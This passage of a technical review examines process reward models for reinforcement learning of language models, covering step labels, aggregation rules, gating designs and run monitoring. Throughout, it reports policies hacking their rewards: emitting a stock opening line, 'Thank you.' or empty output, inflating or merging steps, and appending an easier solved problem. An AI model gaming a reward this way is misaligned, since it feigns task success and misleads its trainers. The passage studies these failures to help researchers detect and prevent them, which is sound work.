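When a solution reaches a wrong answer, GRPO penalises its sound steps along with the faulty one. Sound steps also appear in successful solutions, where GRPO rewards them, so the penalties should even out over many rollouts. With a reward that located the faulty step, the model could learn to avoid such errors from fewer rollouts.

### Labels from people

A PRM learns from solutions with a label on every step. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or made the right answer unreachable unless the solver undid it. Every step before the mistake counted as correct. The mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect, even if a later step was a valid calculation. Each label therefore shows whether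 the reasoning up to that point is sound. The researchers dropped about 20% of the data because of inconsistent annotators or ambiguous problems, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their annotators rated each step as good, neutral or bad. Their dataset, PRM800K, is still the most widely used of its kind, but Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues point out in *ScalePRM* (2025) that its 800,000 labels cover only 12,000 problems.

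### Labels from sampled completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the cost of annotators by testing whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given step. A language model, called the completer, finishes the solution eight times, starting just after that step. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The "soft" label is the share of completions that do.

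Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and throws away 5 pencils in total, and the problem is to find how many remain. If a solution starts with "3 × 12 = 36", perhaps seven of the eight completions reach the right answer, 31. The hard label is then 1 and the soft label is 0.875. If it starts with "3 × 12 = 38", seven completions might carry on from 38 while one redoes the multiplication and gets 31. The soft label falls to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, which trains the PRM to score the wrong step as good.

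If the completer succeeds from a step with probability p, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

If the completer repairs a wrong step 5% of the time, that step gets a good label in 34% of cases. If it repairs the step 25% of the time, the figure rises to 90%. The opposite error is common on hard problems. If the completer reaches the correct answer from a sound step only 10% of the time, that step gets a bad label in 43% of cases. Sampling more completions would reduce this second error but increase the first.

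Soft labels become more precise with more completions, but they still measure the completer's chance of success. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish these "value" labels from labels for whether the step itself is correct. A step's value label can change with a stronger completer. Wang and colleagues accept that their definition introduces some noise. They trained with hard labels because these fitted standard language-model training, and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

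On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, a 7-billion-parameter PRM from *Math-Shepherd* scored 31.5 out of 100, and one of the same size trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The gap is large enough to suggest that sampled labels are unreliable for locating errors, even though the two models had different starting points and ProcessBench tests correctness, which puts a model trained on value labels at a disadvantage.

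### Ranking finished solutions

Researchers first used PRMs mostly to choose among finished solutions, which requires combining the step scores into one number. Wang and colleagues use the lowest score, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the scores, treating each as the probability that the step has no error. For some PRMs, the last score is the natural choice because it estimates the chance of success given everything before it.

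| Step scores | Lowest | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.8 |

The last-score rule ranks the first solution higher, while the other two rules rank the second higher. The product also penalises length, because twenty steps that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.36.

The early ranking results favoured PRMs, especially on harder problems. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem and compared three ways of choosing one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

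| Policy and benchmark | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B, MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

Lightman and colleagues had also found a significant advantage for process reward models (PRMs) on MATH. Uesato and colleagues found little difference on the easier GSM8K problems. Choosing among 96 solutions with a PRM left 14.1% of answers wrong, compared with 14.8% for an outcome reward model.

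### The first training results

Training is a harder test of a PRM than ranking because the policy adapts to the PRM's mistakes. In the training experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one the PRM scored highest, and was then trained to imitate the finished solutions. When the PRM also chose among solutions at test time, this training lowered the share of wrong answers from 14.1% to 12.9%. The share of right answers with a wrong step was 3.5% before training and 3.8% after. With an outcome reward model in both roles, the two shares after training were 12.7% and 3.4%, so step labels brought no measurable advantage as a training signal.

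This may be because the outcome reward model had apparently learned to recognise sound steps, at least on simple arithmetic, even though it was trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong. Its predictions after each step unexpectedly agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels.

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO and got better results by giving a reward after each step than by using an outcome reward model. Step rewards raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while the outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. Both rewards came from learned models, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores are better than checking the answer against a key.

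### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs for training

DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation*. The R1 report gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a PRM leads to reward hacking and takes substantial resources to retrain, problems that also led DeepSeek-AI to avoid other learned rewards for reasoning. DeepSeek-AI still considered PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding search, but found their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

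The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly concludes that PRMs often do better than outcome reward models at choosing solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. *VeriGate* also considers PRM scores problematic as the main reward.

### High step scores with almost no right answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only a PRM's scores as the reward. With the PRM Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains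 no mathematical error for the PRM to penalise.

The researchers had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, to test what the Skywork PRM was rewarding. On problems from AIME 2025, the average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounts for (0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246), or 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but this doesn't mean the reasoning was right, since accuracy on the training problems had barely changed. The policy had learned to write elaborate mathematics that the PRM wrongly scored highly.

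Tests on fixed solutions showed little sign of this. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores of a larger Skywork PRM and of the Qwen PRM changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Evidently, a PRM can ignore style in typical solutions and still reward a style that the policy discovers in training. Other edits revealed weaknesses. Removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07 on average, and adding an unfounded assumption to a solution lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15.

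A direct attack was also misleading, because it made the Qwen PRM look safe. The researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. When they added the tokens they found to eight unseen solutions, the average score given by Skywork-1.5B rose from 0.305 to 0.924, while the average given by the Qwen PRM fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The Qwen PRM's score for a solution is its lowest step score, and adding tokens doesn't remove the wrong step. A policy in training can leave out that step, along with all the other mathematics, so a PRM that resists attacks on existing solutions can still fail quickly as a reward.

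The policy in these runs could solve almost none of its training problems, so it had little to gain from trying to solve them. A stronger policy might take longer to start hacking the reward.

The weakness may arise because PRMs judge equations better than prose. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, split each step into a written plan and a calculation, and trained step-level reward models on different parts. The models then guided a search in which Llama-3-8B proposed five candidates for each step. The search solved 86.2% of GSM8K problems when the reward model saw both parts, and 85.8% when it saw only the calculations. When the reward model had to judge the next written plan before seeing its calculation, the search solved only 79.4%, barely above the 78.5% solved without any search. Results on MATH followed the same pattern. The experiment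 didn't train a policy, but if a reward model can't judge written plans, a policy could easily earn high reward with plausible-sounding text.

### Adding the step scores or taking the lowest

*DeepSeekMath* credited each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards, which is the usual way to compute a return in reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues argue that summing the scores encourages reward hacking, and use the lowest score instead. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. An invented four-step solution shows the difference.

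| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2. Outlines a plan | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3. Makes a wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 4. Uses the wrong result | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Summing the scores reinforces the first two steps and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. A second planning step with a score of +0.8 would raise the return for step 1 to +1.9, so the policy can increase its return by planning for longer. If the return is the lowest score instead of the sum, extra planning does not increase it.

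The method, called PURE, gets this effect by changing each score r_i before the usual sum:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T at 0.1, as in the experiments, the four scores in the table become approximately 0, 0, −0.49 and 0.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% to about 30%. When it was the lowest step score, the best checkpoint reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a policy trained only on answer checks. On MATH-500, the PRM runs needed about 30% as many steps as the answer-check run to reach the same accuracy. Across the three base models, final accuracy was about the same with either reward,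 so the clearer benefit of the PRM was speed.

The policy still began hacking at step 270. It output "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM gave these responses high scores. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone, and they delayed it further only by adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems. They explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." can't take into account that no solution follows.

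Summing the step scores rewards the policy for adding harmless steps, while taking the minimum rewards it for leaving out risky ones. In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, the reward from the Qwen PRM was also the lowest step score, and the policy trained against it stopped doing mathematics altogether.

### Changing the number of steps

A policy can also gain reward by dividing its solution differently. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against PRMs that judge every step in writing and then give a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the share of correct steps with the verdict:

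$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the PRM accepts the solution. A failed solution with four correct steps out of five gets 0.32. If the policy splits the four correct steps into 19, the reward rises to 0.38 without any improvement in the reasoning. In a group where every solution fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn even this small difference into a large advantage. In one example, the policy used 19 steps for a problem at training step 80 and 39 steps for the same problem at step 270.

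Another formula had the opposite effect. It divided each step's score by the number of steps in the solution, then subtracted the average over all steps in the group. If a group contains two correct solutions, one with five steps scoring 0.2 each and one with a single step scoring 1, the average over the six steps is 0.33. The first step of the longer solution gets the difference summed over its five steps, 5 × (0.2 − 0.33) = −0.67, and the single step gets +0.67. Training therefore discourages a correct solution because it has more steps. The policy learned to put the whole solution into one step. PURE produced the same behaviour when Cheng and colleagues tried a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps.

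A reward based only on the final verdict doesn't depend on the number of steps, but the policy learned to exploit it too. After failing the assigned problem, it appended an easier one that it could solve. One problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes. The policy answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received full reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to responses with more than one final answer or with any text after the answer.

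### When step rewards don't help a struggling policy

Training with process rewards can fail even when the policy doesn't hack a PRM. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tried many kinds of process reward on two sets of deduction problems. In one, the policy had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, or answer "Unknown" if a link was missing. In the other, it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. The researchers split the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit tags. They tried rewards from a model judge, from the policy's uncertainty, and from rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones. They also varied how they combined these rewards with the final-answer reward.

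None of these designs gave any of the three models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) a useful learning signal. The rule-based version's failure is the most informative, because it didn't rely on a learned model to score each step. Liu, Dhole and colleagues report that good step rewards were very hard to design, and that rewards that seemed plausible for one task didn't carry over to the other.

They give no scores for these attempts, so readers cannot tell how close any of them came. The tasks were also very hard for the models. On the price problems, GRPO with a reward for the final answer taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time. Adding a correct solution to each group of rollouts worked much better, which suggests that a lack of successful examples held the policies back more than a lack of detailed feedback.

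### Better labels and PRMs that reason first

Supporters of process supervision can reply that many of these failures come from weak PRMs. The Skywork PRM that Tiwari and colleagues used for training scored only 36.4 on ProcessBench. Rahman and colleagues made better labels without human annotators or answer keys by having Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A 14-billion-parameter PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench when trained on the majority-vote labels and 66.4 when trained on labels from a checker that could see the right answer. Seeing the answer can bias the checker towards approving faulty steps in solutions that end correctly.

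Formal proof tools can also supply labels for training step-level verifiers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions work that does this, but argues that any learned verifier can still be gamed. It replaces the PRM with programmed checks on each step's inputs and outputs, which is possible only when a solution consists of defined operations.

Having the PRM reason before scoring made the largest difference in training. Rahman and colleagues compared a PRM that gave only a verdict on each step with one that first wrote an explanation of its judgment. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over six mathematics benchmarks.

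| Reward | One attempt | Average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| PRM with verdicts only | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PRM that explains first | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The PRM that explained before scoring did worse on ProcessBench (65.7 compared with 67.5) but trained the better policy. This is further evidence that a model's accuracy on fixed examples is a poor predictor of how well it works as a reward.

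The result shows that training on a PRM's judgment can work better than training on an answer key. It is weaker evidence for rewarding individual steps, because the reward in all the PRM runs in the table was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, subject to the format rules. The PRM was also twice the size of the policy and had learned from a 32-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from knowledge in larger models.

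In a separate comparison on three benchmarks, a method that uses the step judgments more directly did raise accuracy, from 41.1% to 44.0%. It excludes correct steps in rejected solutions, so that training doesn't punish them, and incorrect steps in accepted solutions, so that training doesn't reinforce them. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this method too led to step inflation. As solutions became longer, the PRM missed more of the errors, and the method had fewer steps to exclude.

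### Rewarding progress

A different reply is that PRMs have been rewarding the wrong thing. A step can be correct and useless, like the sentence that promises to solve the problem step by step. Setlur and colleagues proposed in *Rewarding Progress*, from 2024, to reward a step for how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer. With V_t for that chance after step t, the reward is

$$r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

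Suppose three of eight completions succeed when sampled from the problem alone. A step that restates the problem leaves the count at three, so its reward is 0. A step with a key insight raises the count to seven, so its reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = +0.5. If the next step contains a mistake that lowers the count to one, its reward is 1/8 − 7/8 = −0.75.

The rewards for a whole solution add up to the final chance minus the starting one, here 1/8 − 3/8 = −0.25. Splitting the insight into two steps would divide the +0.5 between them without increasing the total, so this reward removes the incentive for step inflation. But estimating V by sampling takes a lot of compute during training, and the policy can exploit a learned estimate like any other PRM. If an answer check supplies the final value, the total depends only on the starting estimate and whether the answer is right, so the policy can't increase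 it with steps that only look promising.

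## Combining step scores with tests and answer checks

A designer can combine step scores with tests or an answer check to get detailed feedback without relying on the step scores alone. Designs differ in which rollouts the step score can affect. Letting it affect more rollouts gives the policy more guidance, but also more chances to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

### Three designs on one group of rollouts

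Let o be 1 if a rollout passes the outcome check and 0 if it fails, and let s be its step scores combined into one number between 0 and 1.

- A weighted sum gives every rollout a reward of o + ws, where w is the weight of the step score.
- A success gate gives o + ws to rollouts that pass and 0 to the rest, so the step score only ranks the passing rollouts.
- A fallback uses o alone if any rollout in the group passes, and s alone if they all fail.

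Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a problem, and w is 1. The last three columns give each rollout's advantage in GRPO.

| Rollout | o | s | Weighted sum | Success gate | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer, clumsy steps | 1 | 0.2 | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| B: wrong answer, polished steps | 0 | 0.9 | +0.59 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| C: wrong answer, average steps | 0 | 0.4 | −0.59 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
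| D: wrong answer, poor steps | 0 | 0.1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The weighted sum reinforces B, although its answer is wrong. With these scores, a weight below 0.5 would prevent that.

Now suppose A makes a mistake in its last line and fails too. The weighted sum and the fallback both give B an advantage of +1.62, while the success gate gives every rollout 0, so there is no update. Reducing the weight w no longer helps, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. B gets +1.62 whether w is 1 or 0.01. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so a small weight would keep the effect small.

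### Adding step scores to every reward

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on school arithmetic and varied the weight of the step score relative to the final-answer score. Their step score was the share of steps that matched the reference solution's calculations, so they needed no learned process reward model. Accuracy was 53.8% with the final answer alone, 49.3% with 10% of the weight on steps, 57.4% with 50%, 61.1% with 90%, and 63.7% with the step score alone. The dip at 10% could be chance, since there is only one result per setting.

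The most accurate policy also had the worst reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the policy trained on answers alone and 60% for the one trained with 90% of the weight on steps. A solution can evidently contain many correct calculations without forming a coherent argument.

*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the weight of the line scores depend on whether the program passes its tests. The PRM scores each line between −1 and 1, according to whether the code so far can still be completed into a passing program. The average line score has a weight of 0.25 if the program fails and 0.025 if it passes, so a failing program can earn at most 0.25 and a passing one gets at least 0.975. Dai, Zheng and colleagues trained with PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards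 within each group, so the line scores keep their small weight even when every program fails.

The policy still exploited the PRM. When the line scores were summed, it wrote extra lines, so the researchers averaged the scores instead. It could also add comments, which are easier to write than working code, so the researchers labeled comments as neutral when training the PRM.

They also used the PRM to initialize PPO's value network, which estimates expected reward. An error in the value network can misdirect credit, but it doesn't add to the policy's reward. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench, in percent. Doubao-Lite is an in-house ByteDance model similar in size to Qwen2.5-7B.

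| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (tests alone) | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Line scores in the reward | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| Starting point for the value network | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Both | 30.1 | 29.8 |

Line scores in the reward added only 1.0 and 0.7 points by themselves. The choice of training data for the PRM mattered more. Doubao-Lite scored 26.9% with a PRM trained on all the collected data, which is worse than with tests alone. The 29.8% came from a PRM trained only on failed programs with a beginning that the policy could complete correctly. The benefit was limited to responses longer than about 100 tokens.

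Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, went further and left the tests out of the reward, using them only to label the PRM's training data. A larger model rewrote single lines of correct programs, and a rewritten line counted as good if the program still compiled and passed its tests. The PRM recognised 84% of good lines but only 65% of bad ones.

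Using the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+ as the policy, this method (PRLCoder) solved 18.7% of the problems in an extended version of MBPP on the first attempt. PPOCoder, which learns from test feedback and similarity to a reference program, solved 18.5%, and a policy trained with a reward model for whole programs solved 20.1%. Given 80 attempts, PRLCoder did best, solving 63.8%, compared with 61.9% for PPOCoder and 57.9% for the policy trained with the whole-program reward model. The line scores therefore seem to have helped the policy more when it had many attempts than when it had one. These results are weak evidence about whether a stronger policy would exploit the PRM, because this policy was small and was trained on 400 short problems.

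### Updating the step scores from outcomes

These PRMs stay fixed while the policy changes. Cui (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which keeps updating its PRM during training and needs no step labels. It relies on a result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). A language model π_φ learns to predict whether a whole response is correct from the logarithm of how much more probable it makes the response than a reference model does. That logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the model also provides a reward for each token:

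$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If π_φ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the reward is log 3, or +1.10. If the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5, the reward is log 0.5, or −0.69.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps only prompts with both correct and incorrect rollouts, updates the PRM on those outcomes, and adds the token rewards to the outcome reward. The result is a weighted sum whose learned part is corrected throughout training. If a style earns high token rewards in wrong solutions, those solutions become negative examples in later updates. R2M, by contrast, updates its reward model on labels that come from the model's own scores.

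Cui reports that reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned starting model by an average of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks. That figure includes the benefit of the outcome rewards, so it doesn't show how much the token rewards added. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* did not improve this kind of PRM, which suggests that outcome labels can replace at least that type of step data.

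### Rewarding reasoning only after a pass

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also published as *Posterior-GRPO*, uses a success gate. The policy writes its reasoning and then a program. A reward model scores the reasoning as a whole between 0 and 1, and the policy receives that score only if the program passes every test. The table shows first-attempt accuracy in percent.

| Policy and benchmarks | Before training | Tests alone | ReCode |
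|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, four code benchmarks | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three maths benchmarks | 24.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |

These gains of 3.5 to 3.6 points are larger than those from line scores in the reward, although the models and training data differ. Most of the gain in mathematics came from solving two more problems on AIME 2024 and a 4-point rise on Minerva Math, while the MATH-500 score didn't change. A model trained with PRIME averaged 48.2% on the same three benchmarks, almost the same as the model trained on answer checks alone, but the two models learned from different data.

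The researchers also tested ReCode without the gate. When they added the reasoning score to every reward, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while accuracy stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as the strict gate. Partial credit evidently still gave too much reward to good-looking reasoning attached to broken programs.

With the gate, the policy can also learn from a group in which every program passes, because the reasoning scores then determine all the advantages, however small the differences between the scores. The reward model's errors therefore affect a success gate most on easy problems, where every program is more likely to pass.

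Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared gates on mathematics problems with three linked questions, the last usually a proof. During training, the prompt included solutions to the first two questions as hints. The judge, o3-mini, decided whether the final answer was correct and rated the reasoning p from 1 to 5. The reward was

$$r = 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\ p/4)$$

for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 45.65% of the test problems after training with this gate. With a soft gate, which let wrong answers earn some reward, accuracy was 4.35 points lower, and without a gate it was 6.52 points lower.

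Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses received a process score of at least 3. The judge's instructions capped wrong responses at 3, so all of these got the highest score allowed. But the test set had only 46 problems, so the two drops amount to two and three problems.

The experiment is better evidence for gating a process score than for using one at all. The researchers also trained with the same reward and gate but with hints from unrelated problems, and found no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. Most of the method's gain therefore seems to come from the relevant hints.

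### Asking the PRM only when every rollout fails

A success gate can't help with problems that the policy never solves, and these can be common. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, *VeriGate* found that 45.6% of prompts from the MATH dataset earned no reward before training, and 39.9% still earned none after one pass. On the harder DAPO-MATH dataset, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%. A fallback would use the PRM on most DAPO-MATH prompts, so it keeps the PRM's influence small only when the policy can already solve most of its problems.

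VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO on groups with both passes and failures. If all rollouts in a group fail, it credits each step with the sum of the PRM's scores from that step onwards, then normalises these sums over all steps in the group. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
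| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | |
| PRM score for the whole solution | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| The same PRM score, only when all rollouts fail | 26.7 | |
| VeriGate's step credit, without the gate | 21.7 | |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

When the PRM score was the whole reward, the smaller policy collapsed to 14.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for GRPO. Using the PRM score only in groups where every rollout failed raised accuracy to 39.6%. The larger policy didn't collapse, but its training changed only a small set of added weights, which may have kept it from moving far enough to exploit the PRM.

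VeriGate's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, it gained 3.0 on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one. Much of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, and the larger model's improvement on AIME amounts to one problem. Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the smaller model's gain without a PRM, so a designer should try Dr. GRPO first.

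VeriGate proves that its advantages don't change if a PRM error shifts or rescales all the summed scores for a prompt equally. This removes one way to exploit the PRM, but an error that favours a certain style still changes the advantages when only some rollouts use that style. Because VeriGate sums step scores, it can also favour rollouts with extra steps.

The fallback also relies on the PRM where it is least reliable. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH. In an experiment on 2,969 MATH prompts that the smaller policy had failed completely, the reward from the answer check stayed close to zero under every method. Even so, the policy trained on those prompts with VeriGate averaged 24.7% on the six benchmarks, compared with 14.9% for the one trained with GRPO. The PRM's guidance therefore helped with easier problems, even though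 it didn't help the policy solve the hard ones.

### Longer agent tasks

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested learned process scores on agents that search the web and use tools. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that added 0.3 times a reward model's score for the whole attempt to an answer check. Compared with using the answer check alone, this raised accuracy from 34.0% to 36.9% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and from 32% to 41% on xbench, a search benchmark.

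When the policy also used the reward model's written critiques to revise its attempts during training, it reached 43.7% on GAIA. The critiques therefore added more on GAIA than the score did. The experiment used no gate. It also doesn't test rewards for single actions, because the reward model scored complete attempts.

There is less evidence for long programming tasks. In the survey by Masud and colleagues, the main systems for fixing bugs in repositories still train on test results. ReCode's training limited outputs to about 4,000 tokens, while long reasoning can exceed 30,000. *VeriGate* covers only mathematics and lists code, tool use and long-horizon planning as untested.

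### When the outcome check is wrong

A success gate blocks reward for persuasive reasoning that reaches a wrong answer only if the outcome check rejects that answer. Suppose the check in the four-rollout example accepts B as well as A. With the outcome alone, both get an advantage of +1. With the success gate, B gets +1.38 and A gets +0.52, so B, the false positive, has more than twice the influence of A, the correct solution. If A had the polished steps and B the clumsy ones, the advantages would swap. The gate therefore reduces the damage from false positives only if the reward model scores them below correct solutions.

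ReCode's reward model is only modestly good at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. It preferred the sound reasoning in 62.6% of 219 pairs, where chance is 50%. Dai and colleagues argue that checking intermediate steps matters less for code because wrong programs are unlikely to pass several unit tests. But Rajan's audit found exploitable tests in a substantial share of tasks, so we can't assume that unit tests will catch wrong programs.

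The fallback has a different weakness, which is that it relies on the check to recognise correct answers. If the check wrongly rejects A, the whole group appears to have failed. The PRM scores then reinforce B and discourage A, whereas outcome-only GRPO would make no update. This could happen often with a strict answer checker, like the rule-based one in the TinyV experiments. The fallback could help if the answer key is wrong and the PRM happens to rank the correct solution highest.

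A PRM trained on results from the same tests can't be relied on to catch the tests' mistakes. PRIME's updates treat an incorrect solution that passes as correct, and can give credit to the steps that produced it. Ye and colleagues found that the original MBPP tests accepted some rewritten lines that contained errors, and they added tests before labelling their data.

In H²R, the gate is itself a model judge. Two of the researchers reviewed 20 randomly chosen verdicts without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with 19. This supports using the judge for evaluation, but it doesn't show how accurate the judge would remain if a policy were trained for much longer to satisfy it.

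## Watching a run and judging its result

The training reward can't be used to detect the verifier's errors, so the designer needs a second measurement during the run. A higher benchmark score at the end also needs checking, because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the reward.

### Comparing the reward with an oracle

The most useful check is to score a sample of the policy's current rollouts with an oracle that never supplies the reward. The oracle can be a larger hidden test suite for code, or a stronger model that reviews the answer checker's verdicts for mathematics. Training already produces the rollouts, so the only extra work is running the oracle. Egashira and colleagues scored every training rollout with both the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Each question was new, so the policy had not already trained on the questions it was scored on.

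Comparing the two average scores can hide errors, because false positives and false negatives cancel. If a share a of the responses is correct, the average proxy reward exceeds the average true reward by

$$(1-a)\,\rho^+ - a\,\rho^-$$

When half the responses are correct and both error rates are 20%, this gap is zero even though a fifth of the rewards are wrong, so the designer should count the two kinds of error separately.

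Suppose the designer checks 200 rollouts every 50 steps, and the verifier has no false negatives. At step 100 the verifier accepts 60% of the rollouts and the oracle accepts 55%. At step 150 they accept 75% and 54%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 21, with 95% margins of about 3 and 6 points, so the growth is unlikely to be due to chance. The designer should stop the run, go back to the checkpoint with the best oracle score, and read the responses that only the verifier accepted. The final evaluation should use fresh prompts, because that checkpoint may have scored best partly by luck.

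The gap between reward and correctness can appear late in a run, and it can appear even when the verifier is an ordinary program. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the policy had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the rule's labels. Policies learned to list the labels instead, and the reward and the oracle diverged from about step 250. In another run, which used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

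If the oracle is a model, the policy may fool it too, as happened when gpt-oss-120b rewarded invented platform rules, so people should read some of the responses that both the verifier and the oracle accept.

### Symptoms and how to confirm them

Some warning signs are visible without an oracle. Most of them also have harmless explanations, so each needs its own test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
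|---|---|---|
| Reward close to its maximum | The verifier accepts almost everything, or the problems are too easy | Score accepted rollouts with the oracle |
| Responses suddenly get shorter | The verifier accepts stock phrases, or a step scorer penalises attempts at the problem | Read the shortest accepted responses |
| Responses suddenly get longer | A rubric rewards extra content, or a PRM rewards extra steps | Shorten responses without changing the solution, then rescore them |
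| Nearly all responses open the same way | The opening triggers false positives | Add the opening to wrong responses and rescore them |
| Empty or garbled outputs | The verifier accepts responses without content | Send it blanks, single symbols and random text |
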